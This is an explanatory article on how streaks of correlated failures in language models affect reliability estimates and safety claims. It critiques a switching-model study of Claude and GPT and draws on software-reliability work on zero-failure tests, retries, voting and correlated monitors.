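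The prior for each domain has four settings. Two describe the expected success rate, and two describe how similar the groups are likely to be. An assessor gives an interval for each setting, such as an expected success rate between 80 and 90 percent. In its main experiments, HIP-LLM samples 160 combinations of settings per domain and reports an envelope around the resulting distributions. In its sensitivity tests on benchmark results, changing the expected-rate settings mainly moved the envelope, while changing the similarity settings mainly changed its width.

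Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also simulated an AI model with a known success rate of 58.6 percent. With tasks weighted by the sizes of the test sets, the median estimate ranged over 0.38 percentage points across priors with 1,900 outcomes, and over 0.06 points with 19,000. An estimate should depend less on the prior as data accumulate, but the printed results need checking because two of the other ranges for the larger test lie outside their own 90 percent intervals.

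The envelope covers uncertainty about the prior but not about independence, which HIP-LLM assumes for the outcomes of separate tasks. To look at the effect of memory, the researchers ran about 300 reading questions in one continuous session. They represented this effect by raising the success rate on those questions from 91.5 percent to 94.0 and 94.5 percent, and the envelopes moved smoothly. This test doesn't show how streaks would affect the results, because raising the success rate doesn't make outcomes depend on each other.

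The same idea applies to the choice between independence and a chain. For the 1,001-item record with two adjacent failures, suppose the set contains every Beta(1, *b*) prior with a mean between 1 and 50 percent for the failure rate after a failure, and only Beta(1,99) for the other rates. The Bayes factor then ranges from 2.6 to 20. If the prior probability of streaks may also range from 10 to 50 percent, the probability of streaks after seeing the data ranges from 23 to 95 percent. For the record with no adjacent failures, this probability ranges from 2 to 49 percent.

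These ranges show how little four failures can settle, but they depend on which priors the evaluator allows. If she allows every conceivable prior after a failure, the factor for two adjacent failures can be anything from 0 to 29, so she has to defend the limits of the set much as she would a single prior.

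## What did the switching-model study of Claude and GPT find?

The July 2026 study by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues is probably the most direct attempt so far to find streaks in the failures of recent language models. They fitted switching models to the answers of Claude and GPT in long conversations. In two of four cases, a model with several hidden states predicted better than one that assumes independence. They conclude that assuming independence may make reliability estimates overconfident. That may well be true, but the study is weak evidence for it, because the differences in prediction are tiny and the switching model gives nearly as much uncertainty when the outcomes are independent.

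### Four long conversations

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each had one conversation about reasoning and one about coding. The reasoning conversation began with BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about short passages, then moved to RACE-H's multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. The coding conversation began with data-science problems from DS-1000, then moved to basic Python problems from MBPP. Each item arrived as a new message, and all earlier questions and answers stayed in the context. A program checked the reading answers against a key and ran the code against tests.

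This produced four outcome sequences, each from a single session. RACE-H always came after BoolQ, so a decline caused by a long context would look the same as one caused by RACE-H. *Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in its own tests, where conversation depth and question difficulty change together because the question order is fixed.

Neighbouring items can also cover the same topic. The paper prints the first three tasks of GPT's coding session. The second and third both concern connected regions in an image, so a model that misunderstands such regions may fail both.

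### The two statistical models and their priors

The switching model has one hidden state for the whole conversation, and each dataset has its own success rate in each state. With three states and two datasets, the model has six success rates and six free transition probabilities. The comparison model, HIP-LLM from the same group, has one success rate per dataset and assumes independence, which makes it equivalent to a switching model with one state.

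As in HIP-LLM, the success rates in a conversation share a beta distribution, with mean μ and concentration ν. The mean has a beta prior, and the concentration has a gamma prior, which covers all positive numbers. Each row of the transition matrix has a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two possibilities. The starting probabilities are fixed, with every state equally likely. The paper doesn't give numerical settings for these priors or test how much the results depend on them.

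To choose the number of states, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues fitted each version to the first 70 percent of a sequence and calculated its predictive log score on the last 30 percent. The last two columns of this table are not in the paper but follow from its scores by arithmetic:

| Conversation | One state (independence) | Two states | Three states | Four states | Gain from three states over one | Probability of the held-out outcomes, three states divided by one |
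|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.427 | −72.228 | −72.215 | −72.212 | +0.212 | 1.24 |
| Claude, coding | −21.539 | −23.120 | −23.047 | −22.950 | −1.508 | 0.22 |
| GPT, reasoning | −70.203 | −70.374 | −70.379 | −70.369 | −0.176 | 0.84 |
| GPT, coding | −25.633 | −25.404 | −25.363 | −25.341 | +0.270 | 1.31 |

Models with four states scored highest for Claude's reasoning and GPT's coding, but the researchers chose three because the fourth added very little and required 1.78 times the computation. The same argument favors two states over three, since for Claude's reasoning the third state adds only 0.013 to the score and requires 2.25 times the computation.

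### How much is a margin of 0.2 worth?

For Claude's reasoning, the three-state model made the held-out outcomes 1.24 times as probable as the independence model did. If these two models were equally likely after the first 70 percent of the session, the held-out outcomes would raise the probability of the three-state model to 55 percent. For GPT's coding, they would raise it to 57 percent.

*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) suggests judging the size of such differences by comparison with a simpler problem. If 60 percent of people would answer yes to a question, forecasting 60 percent instead of 50 improves the log score by 0.02 per person. A gain of 0.21 is therefore about the same as the gain from making this better forecast for ten or eleven people.

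Across all four sequences, the independence model's scores total −189.8, compared with −191.0 for the three-state model, so it makes the combined held-out outcomes 3.3 times as probable. Most of the difference comes from Claude's coding, where the three-state model did noticeably worse. Outcomes could still be dependent in one conversation and independent in another, but if the better model is chosen separately for each sequence, some will be chosen by chance.

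The held-out stretches were also fairly short. The paper doesn't state their length, but we can estimate it from the scores. At a success rate of about 89 percent, a good forecast loses around 0.35 per item, so a score of −72 suggests roughly 200 held-out reasoning items. The same calculation gives about 40 items for GPT's coding, where success was less common.

We can use the constructed 201-item record to see how much a single pair of failures can affect this kind of test. Suppose we fit the Markov chain and the independence model to the first 140 transitions, with uniform priors, and score them on the last 60. Fourteen of the failures are in the first part and six are in the last.

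| Adjacent pairs of failures in the first 140 transitions | In the last 60 | Gain for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | +1.24 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.53 |

Moving one pair to the other side of the split changes the result by 1.77 and reverses the conclusion. Claude's margin is less than an eighth of that change. In the 1,001-item record, the only adjacent pair would usually fall outside the last 30 percent, so that portion would have no streak to predict.

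Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues report no standard errors, which would help show whether the margins could be luck. In an example from *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015), a difference of 10.2 between two models' scores has a standard error of 5.1. Standard errors would still need careful interpretation. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) explains that the estimated uncertainty can be misleading when two models predict about equally well, as they do here.

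The fixed order makes the coding scores especially hard to interpret. In the HIP-LLM study, which used the same datasets, MBPP made up 20 percent of the coding tasks. If the conversations had the same mix, every MBPP task was in the held-out part, and the statistical models had to forecast MBPP results from only the prior and the DS-1000 success rate. The difference in score between the one-state and three-state models could then come from how each model applies the DS-1000 rate to MBPP, rather than from streaks.

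### Claude's three states

The fitted model of Claude's reasoning has one good state and two worse ones. The average stays follow from the transition probabilities.

| State | Success rate | Probability of staying for the next item | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 97.8% | 45 items |
| 2 | 16.2% | 93.9% | 16 items |
| 3 | 66.0% | 95.2% | 21 items |

If this is accurate, Claude sometimes gets most answers wrong over a stretch of about 16 items. That would be a striking finding, but the researchers say only that the states' different success rates and persistence are consistent with their choice of three states.

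However, the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In the long run, a system with this transition matrix would be in state 1 for 50 percent of items, state 2 for 23 percent and state 3 for 28 percent. Its success rate would be 69 percent, but the paper's estimate for Claude's reasoning is 89 percent. To reach 89 percent with these three rates, Claude would have to be in state 1 for at least 79 percent of items.

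One possible reason is that the averages mix up the states' names. The prior seems to treat all states alike, and the paper mentions no step to keep the names consistent across the thousands of fitted parameter sets. Another possible reason is that the single session was unusual, with much more time in the good state than the matrix predicts.

The gap between the success rates is also weaker evidence than it looks. The fitting procedure uses the outcomes to assign each item to a state, so it tends to put failures in a bad state, and some gap would appear even in a random sequence.

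The equal starting probabilities cause a separate problem for forecasts. The researchers correctly argue that the starting state matters less as a session goes on. But for the first item of a new conversation, the model averages the three success rates equally and predicts 59 percent success. Nothing in the results suggests that Claude fails two-fifths of reading questions at the start of a conversation.

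### Are wider intervals a sign of streaks?

The conclusion that HIP-LLM, the independence model, is overconfident rests mainly on the width of the intervals for the success rate. For Claude's reasoning, the three-state model gives a much wider interval than HIP-LLM, but for Claude's coding, where the one-state model did best, the two intervals are nearly the same. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues take this to mean that HIP-LLM understates uncertainty because it counts related outcomes as separate pieces of evidence.

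They also reordered Claude's outcomes and fitted the switching model again, keeping three states for reasoning:

| Order of Claude's reasoning outcomes | Estimated success rate | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 0.218 |
| Fully shuffled | 88.9% | 0.228 |
| Shuffled in blocks | 89.5% | 0.205 |

Full shuffling destroys any streaks except those that arise by chance. The interval grew slightly after shuffling, but it should have become much narrower if streaks had made it wide. The researchers say that task order doesn't change their main conclusion, but a conclusion about serial dependence should change when the order is random.

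The small differences between the rows may not mean much. Another test in the paper, apparently of the same three-state model on the original order, gives an interval 0.203 wide, compared with 0.218 in the table. That difference is larger than the one between the original order and full shuffling.

A model with several states gives wide intervals partly because it divides the data among them. The constructed record with 20 failures is a simpler example. With a uniform prior, the independence model's failure rate has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The chain estimates the failure rate after a failure from only 20 items. That estimate has a standard deviation of 9.7 points in this record, where ρ is 0.22. The standard deviation is still 7.2 points if we rearrange the failures so that ρ is zero, so most of the extra width is not due to clustering.

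A shuffle test would have been more informative. The researchers could have shuffled the outcomes within each dataset several hundred times, fitted the one-state and three-state models to each shuffled sequence, and counted how often the three-state model won by at least 0.21. If that happened often, the original margin would not be evidence of streaks.

### Results on synthetic data

The best evidence for the method comes from the tests on synthetic data. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues generated one dataset from a switching process that stayed in its current state with probability 0.90, and another from an independent process. They knew the true success rate in both, so they could measure the error of each estimate.

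| Synthetic data | Fitted model | Error in success rate | Interval width | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Switching model | 0.0006 | 0.162 | −716.73 |
| Dependent | HIP-LLM | 0.0075 | 0.024 | −737.65 |
| Independent | Switching model | 0.0217 | 0.146 | −718.23 |
| Independent | HIP-LLM | 0.0080 | 0.026 | −717.93 |

On the data with dependence built in, the switching model's log score is 20.9 higher than HIP-LLM's, which makes the held-out outcomes about a billion times as probable. So the method can detect persistent states when the states are distinct and there are enough data. On the independent data, HIP-LLM's log score is 0.30 higher, and the researchers rightly point out that the correct model gets the better score.

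But 0.30 is also larger than either of the switching model's wins on the real data, so differences of this size evidently occur even when there is no switching to find. The synthetic sequences were also much longer. A coin-toss forecast loses 0.69 per item, so a score near −717 suggests at least 1,000 held-out outcomes. At the same gain per item, 200 outcomes would produce a margin of roughly 2 to 4, compared with Claude's 0.21, although a model fitted to less data would gain somewhat less.

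The interval widths show the same problem that shuffling did. On independent data, the switching model's interval is nearly six times as wide as HIP-LLM's, and adding real dependence widens it only from 0.146 to 0.162. A wide interval from this model is therefore not evidence of streaks.

The switching model's interval on the dependent data is also far wider than clustering would justify, at 6.6 times the width under independence. In a process with two states and a 0.90 chance of staying in the current state, clustering can make the correct error bar for the long-run success rate at most three times as wide as under independence. With three states that switch evenly among themselves, the limit is about 3.5 times.

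HIP-LLM's interval on the dependent data may not have been overconfident. Its error of 0.0075 is less than half the interval's width, so the interval probably contained the true value. The switching model's error was much smaller, but this was probably luck, because with an interval that wide, an error of 0.0006 or less should happen only about once in a hundred tries. To show that independence produces overconfident intervals, the researchers would need to generate many datasets and count how often each model's interval contains the true value. A 95 percent interval is overconfident if it contains the true value only 70 percent of the time, and too wide if it contains it every time.

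### What a stronger study would need

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They warn that conversations built from benchmarks don't represent natural use, in which people switch topics and react to the answers. They also caution that the results aren't direct evidence of errors building up in real contexts. Their switching model assumes transition probabilities stay the same throughout a session, so it doesn't account for a context that becomes more harmful as it grows.

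The study appears to have no published reply, replication or later version. The closest independent work, *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026), also models conversations as Markov chains and studies how earlier turns, such as ones with hallucinations, bias later ones. It didn't test the same models on the same sequences, so it can't confirm the three states.

The study has no fresh-context control. Both statistical models describe outcomes from continuous conversations, so comparing them can't show whether the conversation affected those outcomes. The HIP-LLM study cleared the context between tasks, but it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved about 48 percent of coding tasks, compared with an estimated 66 percent for Sonnet 4.6 in the continuous session. The newer model, the retained context or some other change in the test could explain the rise.

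If the researchers also ran each item in its own fresh session, they could fit the one-state and three-state models to both sets of outcomes. If the three-state model fit better by a similar margin in the fresh sessions, earlier answers could not explain its advantage. If it fit better only in the continuous session, the context would be a likely cause, though not necessarily the earlier mistakes in it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares a full dialogue history with a fresh start, notes that the two conditions also differ in context length and message position.

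Failures can cluster without changing average accuracy, so comparing averages isn't enough to test for streaks. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) put 200 questions from the BBQ benchmark to Claude Haiku and ChatGPT Instant, first in one continuous session and then each in a fresh request. It found no significant difference in accuracy for either model (*p* = 0.57 and 0.97). With about 600 answers per condition and accuracy near 84 percent, the study would have missed a difference of less than four points.

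Repeated sessions would show whether the bad spells return. If Claude's gain of 0.21 were real and stayed the same in every session, it would take about 22 held-out stretches of the same length to reach a probability ratio of 100. The order of the items should differ between sessions, so that RACE-H doesn't always come last. The researchers could then hold out whole sessions and calculate the standard error from how much the gain varies between them.

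Varying the priors would show how much of the result comes from the data. A uniform Dirichlet prior for three states gives a probability of only 0.25 percent to a state lasting 20 or more items on average, compared with 5 percent for two states. Long stays found with such a prior would be stronger evidence than long stays found with one that favours persistence.

The prior for ν matters at least as much, because ν controls how far apart the states' success rates are likely to be. With a mean success rate of 90 percent, the rates have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points if ν is 1 and 6 points if ν is 25. For HIP-LLM, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used a range of priors under which the expected ν runs from 0.04 to 25. Repeating the July comparison over that range would take little work, since it needs no new answers from Claude or GPT. With margins as small as 0.21 and 0.27,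 the preferred number of states could easily change.

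## What do streaks do to a safety claim?

When failures come in streaks (positive persistence), the error bar on a measured failure rate widens. Streaks weaken a safety claim more when it rests on a test with no failures, because such a test can't be used to estimate how long a streak would last once it began.

### The effective sample size

If outcomes are independent, the number of failures in *n* items has variance *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate. If they are dependent, we have to add the covariance of every pair of outcomes. In a Markov chain, two outcomes *k* places apart have correlation ρ^*k*, and in a long test nearly every outcome has a neighbour at that distance on both sides, so

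```
variance = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …)
         = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)
```

In the constructed record of 201 outcomes, ρ is 0.222, so the factor (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) is 1.222/0.778, or 1.57. Dividing 201 by 1.57 gives an effective sample size of 128, meaning that 128 independent outcomes would measure the failure rate equally well. The standard error rises from 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points.

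This correction is very uncertain. Only 20 items follow a failure, so the standard error of ρ, calculated without assuming independence, is about 0.10. Values of ρ within two standard errors of the estimate give effective sample sizes from about 80 to 195. For the 1,001-item record with four failures, the effective sample size depends mostly on the prior. It is about 500 when ρ is estimated with uniform priors and about 970 when ρ is estimated with Beta(1,99) priors.

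The formula is also wrong for streaks that don't follow a Markov chain. For the switching model with failure rates of 2 and 18 percent, where ρ is 0.064, it gives a factor of 1.14 instead of the true 2.3. An evaluator who relied on it would think that 201 items were equivalent to 177 independent ones, when they are equivalent to 88.

A safer method is to run many separate sessions and treat each one as a cluster in Miller's clustered standard error. The spread between sessions then includes the effect of any dependence within them, so there is no need to estimate ρ. This method requires many sessions that are independent of one another. A service fault that affects several sessions at once would still make the error bar too short.

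### 3,000 passes and no failures

Suppose a system passes 3,000 items in a row. If outcomes are independent and the system fails 0.1 percent of the time, it had a 5 percent chance of doing so (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The evaluator can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that a failure is followed by another failure 90 percent of the time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out the probability of a clean test in this case from a Markov chain that the statistician Jerome Klotz described in 1973. Let *p* be the average failure rate, *q* the failure rate after a failure and *r* the failure rate after a pass. For the average to stay constant from one item to the next, *p* must equal *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *r*, which fixes *r*:

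```
r = p × (1 − q) / (1 − p) = 0.001 × 0.1 / 0.999 = 0.0001

P(3,000 passes) = (1 − p) × (1 − r)²⁹⁹⁹ = 0.999 × 0.741 = 0.74
```

If a system fails on 0.1 percent of items and its failures come in runs of ten on average, a new run begins only about once in 10,000 items. The system therefore has a 74 percent chance of passing a 3,000-item test without a failure.

| Failure rate after a failure | Average run of failures | Chance that a system with a 0.1% failure rate passes all 3,000 | Clean items needed to claim less than 0.1% | What 3,000 clean items support |
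|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independence) | 1 | 5% | 3,000 | below 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 22% | 6,000 | below 0.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 74% | 30,000 | below 1% |
| 99% | 100 | 97% | 300,000 | below 9% |

The last two columns use 95 percent confidence. When failures come in streaks, the evaluator needs 1/(1 − *q*) times as many clean items, a factor equal to the average length of a run of failures.

The effective sample size overstates the chance of a clean record. With ρ at 0.9, the variance factor is 19, so 3,000 items would count as 158 independent ones. A system with a 0.1 percent failure rate would pass all 158 with a probability of 85 percent, but the correct figure for the 3,000 items is 74 percent. The variance factor is too large here because a few very long runs add a lot to the variance of the failure count, whereas a run of any length spoils a clean record.

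### Why clean data cannot reveal persistence

In a test with no failures, every item after the first follows a pass. The evaluator therefore learns a lot about *r*, the chance that a streak begins, but nothing about *q*, which determines how long it lasts. A shuffle test can't detect streaks here because shuffling a sequence of passes doesn't change it. In a Bayesian analysis with separate priors for *q* and *r*, the distribution for *q* after 3,000 passes is practically the same as before the test.

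But the average failure rate depends on both:

*p* = *r* / (*r* + 1 − *q*)

If *r* is 0.1 percent, the average failure rate is 0.2 percent when *q* is 50 percent and 9 percent when *q* is 99 percent. More clean items of the same kind will lower the estimate of *r*, but they can't show which of these values of *q* is right.

The evaluator can estimate *q* by inserting a wrong answer into the context, as Sinha and colleagues did, and checking whether the model fails the next item. If the model passes the next item in all of 59 such trials, she can claim with 95 percent confidence that *q* is below 5 percent. She then needs only about 5 percent more clean items than under independence, although this claim and the safety claim together hold with only about 90 percent confidence. The test covers only streaks that start in the context. To learn about outages, she would need the provider's incident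 logs.

She can also spread the tests out. Suppose service faults last for ten requests on average, with the same *q* of 90 percent, and she tests one in every 50 requests the service handles. The correlation between consecutive tests is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so 3,000 passes are almost as strong evidence as 3,000 independent ones. She still runs 3,000 tests, but they have to span 150,000 requests.

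Spacing items out or running them in fresh sessions can't support a claim about long sessions. A model that passes 3,000 items in 3,000 new conversations may still fail often at the 200th item of a single conversation. The formulas above don't apply in that case because they assume a constant average failure rate.

### Long stretches of use

For someone who uses the system, the important question may be whether it will get through the next 20 or 1,000 tasks without a failure. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues calculate this for a switching model one task at a time. The probability of *n* successes in a row, starting in a given state, is

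R(*n*, state) = (success rate in that state) × (average of R(*n* − 1, next state) over the possible next states)

In the switching model with failure rates of 2 and 18 percent and a 95 percent chance of staying in the same state, two successes in a row have these probabilities:

```
starting in the good state:  0.98 × (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.82) = 0.953
starting in the bad state:   0.82 × (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.82) = 0.679
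average:                                                          0.816
```

Independent outcomes with the same 10 percent failure rate would give 0.81. The gap grows as we repeat the step:

| Successes in a row | Independence | Markov chain fitted to the 201-item record | Switching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 4.1% |

All three systems fail 10 percent of the time, but the one with the longest bad spells is the most likely to complete 50 tasks without a failure. A session that starts in the good state has a 37 percent chance of 20 successes in a row, compared with 10 percent for one that starts in the bad state.

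Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues apply the recursion to their fitted models of Claude and GPT, and estimate the chance of 20 successes in a row at 13.0 percent for one model and 14.6 percent for the other. If outcomes were independent, Claude's estimated success rate of 89.3 percent on reasoning items would give 20 successes in a row only 10.5 percent of the time. The difference doesn't show that streaks helped, because averaging over an uncertain success rate also raises the figure. A higher success rate increases the chance of 20 successes more than an equally lower rate reduces it. With an interval as wide as the one in the study, averaging would raise 10.5 percent to about 18 percent even if the outcomes were independent. The published figures also average the chance for a reasoning-only session with the chance for a coding-only session, so they don't apply to a user who mixes the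 two.

The effect is much larger when failures are rare and persistent. Take 1,000 tasks and an average failure rate of 0.1 percent, so that we expect one failure in either case:

| | Independence | Failure rate of 90% after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 90% |
| Average number of failures if there are any | 1.6 | 10 |
| Chance of three or more failures in a row | about 1 in a million | about 8% |

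The clustered system is safer if the first failure causes all the harm, for example by leaking a password, because fewer stretches of use contain any failure. It is far worse if its surroundings can tolerate a single error but not several in quick succession, as with many control systems.

The advantage also exists only because we held the average failure rate fixed. If two systems are equally likely to start failing after a pass, the more persistent one has just as many streaks, and each lasts longer.

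### Retries and repeated checks

Many systems that use language models try again after a failure, or have a second model check the first one's answer. How much this helps depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. If a system fails 0.1 percent of the time and failures are independent, the first attempt and the retry both fail in about one in a million tasks. If the retry fails 90 percent of the time after a first failure, both fail in 0.09 percent of tasks, so retrying removes only a tenth of the failures.

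Waiting helps if the cause passes with time. In a Markov chain, the failure rate *k* items after a failure is *p* + (1 − *p*) × ρ^*k*. In this example, the rate is still 35 percent after ten items and takes about 45 items to fall to 1 percent. If earlier mistakes caused the failure, a retry in a fresh context will probably work better. If an outage caused it, a retry with another provider will work better. Neither retry is likely to help much if the prompt itself is the problem, as it often was in Broadwater's repeated tests.

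Voting has the same weakness. Suppose a model answers each question three times, we keep the majority answer, and each attempt is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, at least two of the three are wrong for 2.8 percent of questions. If they have an intraclass correlation of 0.25, as in the example with 40 passages, the share rises to 6.8 percent.

Correlation between misses weakens a combination of safety checks most when each check rarely fails. If two monitors each miss 1 percent of dangerous outputs independently, both miss one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, both miss about one in 330. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* criticises a similar assumption in aviation, where the European safety agency promotes using software from two or more separate teams in the belief that this will deliver extremely high reliability.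 An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by testing both monitors on the same outputs and counting how often they miss together, but measuring rare joint misses takes many more dangerous outputs than measuring each monitor alone.

### How software engineers dealt with the problem

Engineers who certify software for power stations and aircraft faced these questions long before language models existed. One common explanation for clustered failures was that a program may fail on a whole region of similar inputs. A control program's inputs change gradually, so once they enter such a region they tend to stay there for a while. Strigini added two more explanations in a 1996 paper on testing process-control software. An initial failure may corrupt the program's internal state, and the program's surroundings may become steadily more demanding. All three have plausible equivalents in language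 models: a run of similar questions, mistakes left in the context, and a session that gets longer and harder.

In the same year, Chen and Mills replaced the assumption of independent tests with a two-state Markov chain. According to Salako and Zhao, Chen and Mills found that positive correlation raises the upper limit on the failure rate that a given test record can support, but that a fairly small correlation changes it little. The formula for clean tests shows the same pattern. If a failure is followed by another 10 percent of the time, the evaluator needs about 11 percent more items than under independence, and at 50 percent she needs twice as many. It is hard to know which case applies, because she has to estimate the dependence from observed failures.

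Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Failure correlation in software reliability models*, called independence perhaps the most restrictive assumption in most software reliability models, and complained that much of the literature did not seriously address it. Their framework uses a Markov renewal process, which combines a Markov chain for the outcomes with a random duration for each run of the program. An engineer can therefore work with hours of operation as well as the number of runs, which would suit an agent whose tasks vary in length. But the framework also needs data on durations, and it doesn't solve the problem of a test without failures.

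Engineers have never fully agreed on these methods. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical techniques of this kind, while the aviation software standard DO-178C rejects them.

### Bounds that allow for doubt about independence

Salako and Zhao object that the earlier models require an assessor to decide whether outcomes are dependent, though she is usually unsure. In their method, she states how likely she thinks positive and negative dependence are, and gives a prior for the average failure rate. She doesn't have to say how strong the dependence would be or how it relates to the failure rate. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the claim that any joint prior consistent with these beliefs would give after a test with no failures.

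The result applies only when the test contains no failures, its items are typical of actual use, and the average failure rate stays constant. Each outcome can depend only on the one before it. The assessor must also start out fairly confident, though not certain, that outcomes are independent and that the system meets the target.

Salako and Zhao tried this on a target from nuclear safety, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. They assigned a 5 percent probability to positive dependence and another 5 percent to negative dependence. As tests without failures accumulated, confidence that the target was met at first rose almost as fast as under independence, then stopped rising and fell towards zero. Positive dependence caused the fall, since negative dependence had no visible effect.

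In a simplified example, an evaluator wants to claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent. She gives 75 percent probability to a good system that fails 0.01 percent of the time and 25 percent to one that fails 0.1 percent of the time, with independent failures in both cases. In a second version, she moves 1 of those 25 percentage points to a system with the same average failure rate of 0.1 percent but complete persistence, meaning that it either passes every item or fails every item. That system passes a test of any length with probability 0.999.

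| Items passed without a failure | Confidence in the good system, independence certain | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | 79% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.3% |

Even the good system would pass all 100,000 items only about once in 22,000 tests. The completely persistent system would almost always pass them all, so a long enough perfect record is evidence that the system being tested is the persistent one.

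A sequel, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024), shows that a small doubt about independence can greatly weaken a safety claim. After a system that can't be free of faults passes 100,000 tests in a row, the method supports 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below 0.0047 percent if the results are certain to be independent. If there is a 0.35 percent probability that they are positively dependent, the limit rises to 10 percent, about 2,000 times higher.

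A system that might have no faults is an exception, because a faultless system would pass any number of tests. If an assessor is 70 percent confident that a system is faultless and puts the probability of positive dependence at 1 percent, her lowest possible confidence that the system meets the target rises with testing but levels off at 98.6 percent. To reach 99 percent, she needs other evidence that lowers the probability of positive dependence to about 0.7 percent. This exception is of little use for language models. Salako and Zhao say that software for self-driving cars can't be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

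A few failures can help a safety claim, because a mix of passes and failures rules out a completely persistent system. Later passes can then raise confidence towards certainty, but this takes much more testing. In an example of self-driving cars, each additional failure greatly increases the distance the cars must drive, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor's initial confidence in the system is too weak compared with her suspicion of dependence, her lowest possible confidence is zero however long the test continues.

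These bounds are probably too pessimistic for many uses. If a completely persistent system passes once, it will pass every later item in that run. The 100,000 passes in the example are therefore excellent evidence that the next item will pass, even though confidence in the average failure rate drops sharply. The worst case matters only if the system will start again under new conditions, as it does when each user opens a separate conversation. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that doubts about independence may affect other measures of dependability differently. They also mention more ordinary causes of a perfect record, such as test items that are too easy and graders that miss failures. Both are real risks in AI evaluations, and checking for them takes much less effort than running another 100,000 items.

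### What recent reliability claims assume

HIP-LLM, a recent method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, estimates the probability that a language model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. It assumes that the outcomes are independent, so the estimate is valid only if each task starts in a new session. According to the paper, long contexts and agents that use memory or tools violate this assumption and need a fundamentally different model. A HIP-LLM estimate therefore shouldn't appear in a safety argument for an agent that works in one context for hours.

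Broadwater, who treats independence as an approximation, wants evaluators to be able to convert a failure probability into an expected number of incidents under heavy use. This conversion is safe because the expected number of failures doesn't depend on how they cluster. A model that fails 0.1 percent of the time will produce 1,000 failures per million requests on average, whether they arrive one at a time or in streaks. But Broadwater also uses the independence model to decide how many responses to collect, and that number does depend on clustering. If responses to a prompt fail in runs of ten, 100 responses with no failures provide only about as much evidence as ten independent responses with no failures.

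A claim about rare failures is easier to judge if it states the independence assumption and how much the bound weakens without it. For the test with 3,000 passes, an evaluator could report with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent if outcomes are independent, and below 1 percent if failures come in runs of ten. She should also report whether the items ran in fresh sessions, over how many days, and what evidence she has about streak length.
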